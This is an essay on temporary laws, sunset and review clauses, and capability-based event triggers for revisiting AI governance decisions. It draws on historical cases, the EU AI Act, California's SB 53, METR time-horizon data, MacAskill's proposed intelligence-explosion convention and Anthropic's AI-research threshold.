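Even a law that lapses can have a lasting effect. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2014) illustrates this with smoking in restaurants. Suppose 95% of a city's restaurants allow smoking, mainly because they always have. No owner wants to be the first to change, because she can picture the smokers she would lose but not the customers she would gain. If all the restaurants had started from a ban, perhaps only 10% would choose to allow smoking. A two-year ban could therefore shift the city to mostly smoke-free restaurants, and this pattern would continue after the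 ban ended.

Letting the ban expire also tests whether the city needed it, which a permanent ban could not do. If smoking returns to 95%, the city learns that people wanted the old pattern and that it did not need a law.

Something like this test happened by accident in Champaign, Illinois, where a smoking ban took effect on 31 January 2007. Opponents of the ban won the council elections, and the council repealed it for bars on 15 May. Every bar had allowed smoking before the ban, but only 30 of the 50 that Ginsburg and colleagues observed allowed it again after the repeal. Some owners said they had come to prefer the cleaner air, or did not want to pay to reinstall their ventilation.

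The 20 bars that stayed smoke-free are weak evidence for the theory, because Illinois was about to ban smoking in all workplaces. The state's House of Representatives had passed the bill two weeks before the repeal, and the statewide ban took effect the following January. Some owners said this was why they had not bothered to switch back. The earlier ban also ended by repeal, so nobody knew in advance that it would be short.

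Stockholm's temporary congestion charge had a different kind of lasting effect, on public opinion. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers to enter the centre, and traffic fell by 22%. When the trial ended, traffic rose almost to its old level. The charge had not created a new habit, but it had given people experience of something they had only imagined. Opposition had been as high as 75% at the start, yet 52% of voters chose that September to bring the charge back, and support reached 70% by 2011.

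The effects of a temporary AI rule might or might not outlast it. If a temporary law made developers publish safety tests, some might keep publishing them after it expired because customers had come to expect them. A temporary ban on training larger models would probably be more like the Stockholm charge, since companies would have the same reasons to train them as before. If the ban were very short, neither habits nor opinions would have time to change.

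### Expiry dates that do not bite

An expiry date forces a decision only if something people care about ends with it. Congress usually authorizes a federal programme in one law, sometimes with an end date, and funds it through separate annual laws. When the authorization runs out, Congress can keep funding the programme. In its report for the 2024 fiscal year, the Congressional Budget Office counted 1,264 expired authorizations and $516 billion in funding for activities whose authorizations had expired. Much of that money was for veterans' health care, whose authorization ran out in 1998. No one wants to close veterans' hospitals, so the lapse has had little practical effect.

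The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government, was set to expire after ten years. Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, opposed a simple extension, and the act lapsed at the start of October 2025, as a government shutdown began. Although Congress had had ten years to prepare, it then made short extensions through spending laws. The first, in November, revived the act until 30 January 2026, and the second moved the date to the end of September.

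The surveillance power known as Section 702 has a better record. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the agencies collect many Americans' messages in the process. Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012 and 2018. In December 2023 legislators could not agree on reforms, so they put a four-month extension into a defence bill. The House debated reforms in April 2024, when an amendment requiring warrants to search for Americans' messages failed on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Congress made other changes and renewed the power for only two years, until April 2026.

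Even here, the threat of expiry is weaker than it seems. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and if Section 702 lapses, existing approvals remain valid until their own end dates. This prevents a sudden gap in intelligence, but it also gives Congress less reason to meet the deadline.

A short extension may give legislators enough time to finish a negotiation, but extensions become a problem when each one only leads to another. Congress could discourage this by allowing one short extension and then requiring a separate vote on the law itself, though it could repeal that requirement.

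Sometimes a temporary measure survives because too many people have come to depend on it. Ginsburg and colleagues give the example of Malaysia, where the commission that drafted the constitution proposed giving Malays preference in public jobs, business licences and scholarships for 15 years after independence in 1957. The preferences were still largely in place more than fifty years later.

### The treaty that stopped expiring

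A forced renewal decision can also be the last one if it makes the rule permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. It required the parties to hold a conference when that term ended and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's deadline forced its parties to decide whether to extend it, and in May 1995 they agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. The nuclear powers badly wanted this result, so other states could ask for something in return. They obtained a stronger review process, disarmament goals that included completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

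They could use this leverage only once. Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and a planned 2012 conference on the Middle East did not take place. Some non-aligned states had wanted a series of fixed periods instead, which would have let them withhold their agreement at each renewal but would also have put the treaty at risk each time. Since most countries thought the treaty made them safer, ending its expiry dates was a reasonable choice, though it meant the treaty would no longer come up for renewal.

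An AI treaty with a single expiry date could likewise be renewed permanently. To keep the question coming up for review, its drafters would have to limit how long each renewal could last. Under a US executive order of April 2025, for example, agencies may extend an energy regulation any number of times, but by no more than five years each time (Jones Day, *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act*, 2025).

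### Whom expiry favours

MacAskill would require reauthorization for every major new law or institution, which makes sense for an institution that might gather too much power. If an AGI project's charter expired after five years, its managers would have to persuade somebody to renew it, as long as somebody could still stop them.

The same requirement works very differently for a safeguard, because companies that want it to expire only have to prevent a majority from renewing it, which is usually easier than repealing a law. *Lasting Legislation* cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's objection that sunset clauses simply give opponents of regulation the advantage of inertia.

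*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty US states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way of reducing the level of regulation. This is some evidence that expiry dates reduce the number of rules as well as making decisions about them better informed. People who think there is too much regulation will welcome this effect.

Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit. The federal ban expired in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent, so its opponents did not need to win a vote to repeal it. But a safeguard can survive its expiry dates if enough people are prepared to defend it each time. Congress repeatedly renewed the temporary parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In 2006 the Senate voted for renewal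 by 98 to 0.

Many safeguards do not have such reliable support, and their risk of lapsing adds up over repeated votes. If a law on AI safety came up for renewal every five years and had an 80% chance of passing each time, it would have only about a 51% chance of surviving three votes and so lasting 20 years. The odds might also get worse, because AI companies could be much richer by the third vote than they were at the first. If there had been no accidents, the companies could say that the law was unnecessary, even if it had prevented them.

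AI bills in the US Congress have put expiry dates on both safeguards and exemptions from them. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deployment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also introduced that year, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Without renewal, the testing requirement would lapse, while companies with waivers would have to follow the waived regulations again.

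The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was temporary too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. Two senators negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Either term could include the whole period in which the important decisions about AGI are made, so the moratorium might have been effectively permanent.

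Legislatures should therefore not put the same expiry date on everything. A measure should have a sunset clause if letting it lapse would be safer than keeping it. Good candidates include emergency powers, exemptions from safety rules and the charters of powerful projects. For a basic safeguard, a legislature could require a review while keeping the rule in force, or have a stricter rule replace it on expiry, which would give companies a reason to renegotiate. As with school budgets, however, whoever controls the new proposal could exploit the threat of the stricter rule.

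Sunset clauses are harder to apply to AI rights because people disagree about whether expiry or renewal is safer. If a legislature gave AI systems some legal protections for ten years, some people would see their expiry as the loss of a safeguard, and others as the end of a risk.

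## Reviews required by a fixed date

A rule with a review clause stays in force even if the review is missed, so legislative deadlock cannot accidentally end a safeguard, as it can under a sunset clause. But this also makes the review easy to ignore, because people who rely on a law soon notice when it expires, while a missed review has no visible effect. A review clause is meant only to make a real decision more likely, without changing what happens if none is made.

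Drafters often add a review clause to win over people who dislike part of a deal. Ginsburg and Dixon describe how the drafters of Brazil's 1988 constitution disagreed over whether to have a presidential or a parliamentary system. Supporters of a presidency prevailed by promising to revisit the choice after five years. Brazil held a plebiscite in 1993, and voters kept the presidency. In Australia, the Capital Territory left social and economic rights out of its Human Rights Act of 2004 but required its attorney-general to report on whether to add them, which helped to reduce opposition. Victoria made a similar promise in its 2006 charter, with a review after four years.

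People who accept a review in exchange for a concession should not value it too highly. Ginsburg and Dixon think Brazil may have kept its presidency because opponents of the presidency had adapted to it, or because voters tend to prefer the status quo. They also point out that parties benefit from taking distinct positions on major constitutional questions, which gives legislators reason to vote with their party at the review. A review is therefore more likely to correct a technical mistake than to reverse a partisan choice. If AI rights became a party issue before the review date, better evidence about AI systems might persuade fewer legislators than the drafters had hoped.

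### Four strengths of duty

Review clauses differ mainly in what they require someone to produce. Many require only that a minister or agency evaluate the rule and publish a report. Nobody has to read the report or act on it. The duty to report is fairly easy to enforce, because a court can easily tell whether a report exists.

A duty to hold a debate makes it harder for a ministry to avoid the subject, and it can bring in people officials would not otherwise have consulted. But the debate can end without a decision.

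A duty to propose a change or explain why not puts the burden on an identifiable person. For example, the UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to publish its reasons if it sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one its independent advisers recommended. Even weak reasons give critics something specific to challenge.

Finally, a clause can require a vote, as in Brazil. A vote to keep the existing rule counts as a decision, so the question does not lapse by default. This is the strongest of the four duties, though not always the most useful. Legislators who had to vote on AI rights before researchers had learned anything new would probably repeat their earlier positions, and a good report might be more helpful. A clause could also require a report first and a vote a year later.

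### France's bioethics laws

French bioethics law covers subjects such as organ donation, embryo research and fertility treatment. One of three laws passed in 1994 required parliament to re-examine it within five years, and each later revision has included a similar requirement. *Une catharsis*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, calls this requirement a curiosity in French law and describes the deadline as partly theoretical. The dates of the actual revisions support the second point.

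| Law in force | Re-examination due by | Next revision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | July 1999 | August 2004 | 5 years |
| August 2004 | August 2009 | July 2011 | almost 2 years |
| July 2011 | July 2018 | August 2021 | 3 years |
| August 2021 | August 2028 | planned for 2028 | none so far |

These figures slightly overstate the delays, because the clauses set a deadline for parliament to examine the law, not to pass a new one. But the government introduced all three revision bills after the deadline, in 2001, 2010 and 2019. The deputy Yves Bur complained about the first delay in a written question to the health ministry (Bur, in *Question écrite n° 31769*), noting that no bill had reached either chamber.

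Five years was ambitious for laws that had taken about ten years to prepare. Missing the date also had few consequences for the government, since the old rules stayed in force. The delay was harder on some of the people living under those rules. For example, the 1994 legislation banned research on embryos, and scientists had to wait until 2004 for parliament to allow exceptions.

When the government drafted the 2011 revision, it tried to drop the review clause. It argued, in an explanation published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that science can suddenly speed up while society may need longer to accept a change, so a fixed date could come too late for some subjects and reopen others for no reason. *Amendement n° 154* (Brindeau, 2011) proposed restoring the five-year deadline. According to the government's impact study for the following revision, also published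 by the Assemblée nationale, the final law set a seven-year limit and required a national public debate before parliament's examination.

The government's objection applies even more strongly to AI, but it is an objection to relying on dates alone. A deadline does not stop parliament from acting sooner. Parliament changed the rules on organ donation between scheduled revisions. The next full revision is still two years away, but on 2 December 2026 deputies voted at first reading to allow doctors, in some cases, to test embryos for abnormal numbers of chromosomes before transferring them during fertility treatment (Claereboudt (2026), in *PMA : les députés votent l'autorisation du diagnostic préimplantatoire des aneuploïdies*).

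A ban can also block the research needed to review it, as happened with that test. *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Leseul, Berthet and colleagues, 2026) explains that parliament kept the ban on the test in 2021 partly because there was too little good evidence that it worked. French researchers had obtained permission for a clinical trial in 2020 but had to stop in 2024 after a court challenge, because the law did not authorise the test. Five years after parliament's decision, the evidence that might have justified lifting the ban was still missing, partly because the ban had kept researchers from collecting it. A temporary ban on building AI systems that might be conscious could have the same effect unless it made an exception for research into whether such systems are conscious.

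### How the French debate works

The National Consultative Ethics Committee (CCNE), an independent advisory body, must organise a public debate before any reform of bioethics law, and at least every five years if no reform is planned. This gives the job of reopening the subject to people who do not depend on the government's timetable. CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse* (2026) describes the most recent debate, which ran from 21 January to 25 May 2026.

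The committee chose ten themes, heard from organisations and worked with sixteen regional ethics bodies, which ran local meetings. It then published a summary of the arguments, without trying to measure how many people held each view. Parliament's science office has to evaluate such a summary, as OPECST (2019) did after the previous debate. The ethics committee also publishes its own opinion, in which it takes positions.

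A citizens' committee considers a few questions in more depth. For the 2026 debate, the organisers drew lots to choose 30 people aged 21 to 78 from volunteers in every region of mainland France (Comité citoyen (2026)). They discussed genetic testing and restraint in medical treatment, but not AI.

AI was among the ten general themes, but only in connection with health. CCNE's *Dossier de presse* (2026) lists the main concerns as the place of humans in medical decisions, data protection, the transparency of the tools and trust in the health system. Of the committee's 118 hearings, 22 dealt with digital technology and AI, compared with 54 on procreation. This process is unlikely to settle whether an AI system can have rights of its own, because the committee's remit is biology, medicine and health. A similar debate on AI rights would need a different mandate and probably different experts.

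The 2021 law also required parliament's science office to evaluate how the law was working within four years. The evaluation came out in June 2026, about ten months late, and contains information that legislators could not have had when they passed the law. For example, women made more than 60,000 requests to freeze their eggs between 2021 and 2025, but only about 18,000 had been able to do so. Parliament had also badly underestimated how many single women would want fertility treatment.

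Leseul and colleagues found that the 2021 law had hardly begun to deal with AI. Doctors now use AI at every stage of care, from prevention to monitoring, and the European Union regulated it in 2024, before France's next revision. Leseul and colleagues recommend better training for health professionals, continual updating of the methods for testing medical AI, and enough resources to enforce the existing rules. They expect to have to update their evaluation before 2028 because the science is moving so fast. They also want a permanent bioethics committee within the science office that could follow developments between the scheduled revisions.

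In June 2026 the ethics committee's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, told deputies that its opinion would follow in November. He also said he had changed his mind about whether a bioethics law every seven years was suitable, and now saw an advantage in it (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 93* (2026)). The hardest questions cut across several subjects, he said, and the French process lets parliament consider them together after hearing from citizens and experts. This seems a good reason to keep a broad review even when parliament passes narrower laws in between. Separate bills on AI companions, AI workers and AI property ownership, for example, could each seem sensible but together give AI systems an incoherent set of rights.

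France has missed every deadline so far, but it has substantially revised its law three times. The 2021 revision opened fertility treatment to single women and female couples. Parliament might have made some of these changes without the review clause. But the deadlines gave deputies grounds to complain, and since 2011 the ethics committee has had to start a public debate whether or not ministers want one. The debate is not binding, and the committee stresses that no fixed political timetable follows it.

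### Charter review at the United Nations

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, many smaller countries disliked the veto that the UN Charter would give the five permanent members of the Security Council. The great powers would not give it up, but they accepted a provision for reviewing the Charter later. Article 109(3) automatically placed a proposal for a review conference on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth annual session if no such conference had been held by then. A majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then approve the proposal, so no permanent member could block the conference alone.

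The Assembly did what the clause literally required. In November 1955 it decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee of all member states to recommend a date. The Security Council agreed the following month. The committee was still recommending delay in the 1960s, and the conference has never taken place.

Article 109(3) of the UN Charter set a deadline for considering a review conference but not for holding one. The General Assembly could therefore comply by deferring the conference again, which it did without setting a new date. A better clause would have set a date for the conference that applied unless members agreed on another. The veto might still have survived, because any Charter amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members, but those members would have had to defend it at a conference called to review the Charter.

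### Canada's constitutional conference

Section 49 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 required the prime minister to convene a conference with the provincial premiers within fifteen years, by April 1997, to review the procedure for amending the constitution.

By then, two attempts at major constitutional reform had failed, and in October 1995 Quebec had come within about one percentage point of voting for independence. Few leaders wanted to reopen the constitution. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien put the amending procedure on the agenda of a first ministers' meeting in June 1996, and the government treated a brief discussion there as enough to satisfy section 49. The premiers did not agree on any changes. A few months earlier, the federal Parliament had used an ordinary law to give Quebec and other regions an effective veto over most amendments, so the procedure had already changed in practice,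 without the review.

Section 49 specified the subject, the deadline and the participants, but did not require the participants to produce anything. The prime minister did not have to commission a study, make a proposal or explain why he thought the existing procedure should stay. Changing the procedure would have required the consent of Parliament and all ten provincial legislatures, which gave the premiers little reason to prepare for a serious negotiation.

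Stronger requirements might not have been enough. The same constitution required conferences on the rights of Aboriginal peoples, with their representatives present, and political leaders held four between 1983 and 1987. These conferences received much more attention than the section 49 review because they had a clearer purpose and directly affected people in the room. The 1983 conference led to a constitutional amendment, but the last one ended without agreement on self-government, which nobody could force the premiers to reach.

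### Emergencies in the US Congress

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 appears to impose the strictest duty of the three. The president can declare a national emergency and use special powers that Congress has granted in other laws. Within six months of the declaration, and every six months while the emergency lasts, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it.

For more than forty years, neither house voted on ending an emergency. The first votes came in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both houses voted to end it, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

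Part of the problem is that the Act requires Congress only to meet to consider a vote, not to hold one. More importantly, it sets no consequence for doing nothing. In the 1980s, a company affected by the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency behind it had ended because Congress had not held the required meeting. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1987. It read the Act as giving people who want to end an emergency a chance to force a vote, not as requiring supporters to win one every six months.

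Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do without a vote in Congress and with little more than a published notice. A 1983 Supreme Court decision gave the president more control by making it unconstitutional for Congress to end an emergency without presenting the measure to him. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which he can veto, so Congress now usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency.

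The 2019 votes happened because members used a fast-track procedure in the Act that prevents leaders from keeping a resolution off the floor. This suggests that a right for individual members to demand a vote may work better than a general duty on Congress, because at least one member will usually want to use it. But a majority can remove this right too. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against one of Trump's tariff emergencies. This stopped the fast-track deadlines from running.

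For an AI law, it would matter who could demand the vote and who would benefit if none took place. Suppose a government took emergency control of the largest AI developers, and its legislature had to consider every six months whether to continue. If the powers continued by default, the government could keep them just by having its allies stay away, so an expiry date would suit such powers better.

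### The EU's evaluation timetable

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess each year whether to change the lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The first two annual assessments were due in August 2025 and August 2026.

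The Commission must report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the Act needs new high-risk categories, wider transparency duties or better supervision. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and then every four years, and assess enforcement by August 2031. Because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the evaluators in 2028 will have little experience of those rules.

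If the Commission does nothing, the Act stays as it is. However, EU institutions and member states can sue the Commission for failing to perform a clear legal duty. Sweden did so after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015, but the Commission did not set the criteria until 2017. A court can therefore enforce a review date, but it may take years.

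Suing over a missing proposal would be much harder, because Article 112 requires the Commission to propose amendments only where the Commission itself finds them appropriate or necessary. The European Parliament can add some pressure by formally requesting a proposal under the EU treaties. If the Commission refuses, it must explain why, which Article 112 alone does not require.

The Commission also has wide discretion over what counts as a reason for change. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined prominent AI governance frameworks and found that their provisions for adaptation do not specify what information should lead to an amendment. For example, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a system to the high-risk list or removing one. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can write detailed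 rules for every development in AI. That is fair, but having no criteria at all makes it easy for the Commission to publish a report each year concluding that nothing needs to change. The Act could list questions that every report must answer, such as which serious incidents involved systems outside the high-risk list.

The interval between reviews also matters. Kolt and colleagues report that the computation used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. At the lower rate, it would grow 256-fold between evaluations held four years apart and more than 16,000-fold over France's seven-year cycle. Growth may not continue at this rate, and computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But a four-yearly evaluation could easily be out of date by the time anyone amended the law.

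### California's yearly check on definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

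A "frontier model" is currently one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Some of the strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If developers find more efficient training methods, a dangerous model might fall below the computation threshold, and a new company might build one before its revenue reaches $500 million. The department has to consider scientific developments, standards elsewhere and whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them.

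The first recommendations are due within weeks, so there is no record yet to judge. If the department misses the date, or the legislature ignores its advice, the old definitions remain. The department cannot change them itself. This limit protects the legislature's authority, but an outdated threshold could remain in force despite several accurate reports.

California's reviewers should at least have some evidence to use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy, when acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Developers must disclose how they manage major risks and report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, the state's emergency services office must also summarize those incidents every year. If several incidents involved companies outside the present definitions,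 the department would find it difficult to recommend no change without explaining why.

Most of the older review clauses set a date but did little to make sure anyone would know more by then. SB 53 does more, and its approach works because its definitions depend partly on things that people can count. A review of AI rights would need other sources of evidence, such as funded research on AI consciousness and access to developers' systems.

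### The UK's report on AI and copyright

The UK's duty came out of a parliamentary fight over whether AI developers may train their models on copyright works without permission. The government had proposed to allow this unless the owner opted out. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used, and the House of Commons removed the amendments each time. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act postponed the question but set a timetable for the government to return to it.

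The responsible minister had to publish a progress statement within six months of the Act's passage in June 2025, and an economic impact assessment and a full report within nine months. The report had to cover subjects such as licensing, enforcement and disclosure by developers. The progress statement was a sensible addition because it let Parliament check that work was under way before the main deadline.

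The government met both dates. Its progress statement in December 2025 reported that 88% of people who answered the consultation through its online survey wanted developers to obtain a licence in all cases, while only 3% supported the government's preferred option at the time. Respondents chose to take part, and many came from the creative industries, so they did not represent the public. Still, when the government published its report in March 2026, it no longer had a preferred option and said it needed more evidence before changing the law.

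The duty was useful because it made ministers examine their plan in public and give it up. But it did not settle what developers may do with copyright works, and developers could keep training models while the government gathered evidence. The Act did not require a bill or a vote after the report, or set a date for another report. Parliament could have required ministers to return within a year with either a bill or a reasoned case for keeping the existing law, and given both houses a vote on it.

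## Event triggers: reopening a decision when AI reaches a threshold

Fixed review dates suit AI badly, because a lot can change between two dates that look close together in a statute.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. The EU will evaluate its AI Act every four years, which is long enough for 11 doublings at the faster rate.

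| Time between reviews | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 48-fold |
| 4 years | 116-fold | about 2,300-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, the top model in METR's January results, had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. If that grew 2,300-fold, it would reach about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work.

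The trend may not continue, and a 2,300-fold longer time horizon would not make a model 2,300 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. But even at the slower rate, legislators would be reviewing a law written for very different systems.

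An event trigger starts a review only when something relevant has happened. If a committee instead held a full review every year, its members would often find little to change and might stop preparing.

### Dates, events and computation

An event trigger can be tied much more closely than a date to the reason for postponing a decision. For example, Forethought's essay on improving the future suggests that restrictions on taking space resources could begin once an intelligence explosion is under way, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Unlike with a date, however, people can dispute whether the event has happened, especially if they would lose money by admitting it.

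MacAskill also suggests a third kind of clock, under which a law would expire after a certain amount of computation. Suppose AI developers use one unit of computation in the first year, and a law lasts for 85 units. If their use quadruples each year, the law expires after four years, because 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. If it grows tenfold each year, the law expires during the third year, and if it doesn't grow, the law lasts for 85 years. Legislators don't have to forecast the pace of AI development, because the clock adjusts to it.

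A law set to expire after a certain amount of computation could expire too late, because better algorithms also drive progress. If AI systems start finding those algorithms, progress could speed up sharply, as the law's drafters feared, while computation grows at its old rate. Someone would also have to measure the computation, including in countries and companies that would rather keep it secret. This kind of trigger might work for a rule about data centres, but it would be a poor guide to when legislators should reconsider AI rights.

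### A convention to govern the intelligence explosion

An event trigger needs an indicator to watch and a threshold at which to act. One person has to measure the indicator, and preferably another has to certify that AI has crossed the threshold. Certification then has to have an automatic consequence, because otherwise legislators can still do nothing.

MacAskill has sketched a proposal for reopening some of the largest postponed questions about AI when the intelligence explosion starts. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed that threshold, guided by indicators such as AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), investment in AI and figures for the wider economy. Once the panel decided that it had, the United States would keep an advance promise to pause frontier AI development for a month, and would host an international convention.

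Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not, for example, steal the leading models. The convention drafts treaties on subjects such as limits on AI development, new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill expects the United States to keep most of the control, and compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose Charter was largely written by Americans. He calls the plan a very high-level sketch, and it leaves out, for instance, who takes the measurements and who appoints the panel.

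He wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before any country is so far ahead that it can ignore the others. It should also come late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion approaching and delegates can use capable AI to help them deliberate. There may be no moment that meets all these conditions. If there is one, a month then is probably more useful than a month now, and a planned convention would give researchers and officials a reason to prepare drafts beforehand. It would also turn a gradual process into a single event, which politicians find easier to respond to.

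One objection is that the leading country would not want to stop. MacAskill replies that by promising to pause, the country makes rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it. He also thinks political leaders will be uneasy about an upheaval that could remove them from power. This is plausible, but it relies on a prediction about how leaders would feel, and they would have to keep the promise when they were most tempted to break it.

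Another problem is that the convention would meet too late if AI went from ordinary to overwhelming within days or weeks. MacAskill thinks such speed is very unlikely and expects the change to take months or a few years. He adds that governments could agree in advance to pause as soon as AI crosses the threshold, before the convention meets. That helps only if the panel can quickly determine that AI has crossed it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks.

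The leading country could also lose its lead in a month's pause if it is only a few months ahead. MacAskill expects the lead to be longer than a month but admits that the plan might fail for this reason. Requiring other participants to pause too should reduce this risk, though a country that did not take part could keep working. Some people in the industry reject any pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He does support legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

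MacAskill thinks the best alternative to the convention is to regulate all these subjects now. He prefers the convention because by then delegates would know more and have better AI tools, and more people would take the problem seriously. This is the usual case for deferral, and it depends on the convention taking place.

A reader who commented on the proposal worried that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never came while the harm from gradual AI progress built up, or that a benchmark might set off the alarm when nothing explosive was happening. The commenter also pointed out that countries that don't believe in an intelligence explosion might make generous promises because they never expect to have to keep them. Relying on a panel instead of a fixed score helps prevent false alarms, but it doesn't address the other two problems.

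### The EU's computation threshold

The EU's AI Act already sets a simple threshold by presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computational operations to train it. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Computation is a convenient indicator because a developer can estimate it before training begins and the figure is hard to dispute. But a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as training runs grow, so the Act lets the Commission change it without a new law. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category, for instance after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and a developer can argue that its model does not belong there.

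Under the EU AI Act, a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ operations takes on duties, but legislators don't have to reconsider anything. They could add a higher threshold that triggers a review. For example, the first training run above 10²⁸ operations could oblige the European Commission to report within three months on whether the Act still covers the right risks.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

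Several AI companies' safety frameworks call for stronger precautions when a model reaches a certain level of ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds, like MacAskill's, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026 the company announced that it had met this threshold, which provides some evidence of how such a trigger works in practice.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

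The choice of indicator greatly affects when a threshold is reached. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress depends on both computation and better software. If only software improvement speeds up, it must become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software also depends on more than researchers' labour, because researchers need computation for experiments. If labour and computation matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that labour would need to speed up about ten times today, since ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic would therefore have reached a threshold of two much earlier if it had applied the threshold to researchers' productivity.

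Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Cotra read METR's work in early November and thought the models had by then crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced its own finding on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models.

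If the July date is right, the announcement came 118 days late, a delay almost four times as long as MacAskill's pause. Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it had failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened. Counting expected progress is a sensible response, because the research behind a new model is already finished by the time the model does well on a benchmark.

Outsiders find forecasts harder to check than results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That might be a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions would be a serious problem if a legislature had to act on the finding. Anthropic has since begun hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's,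 which should help if they are free to report what they see to a public body.

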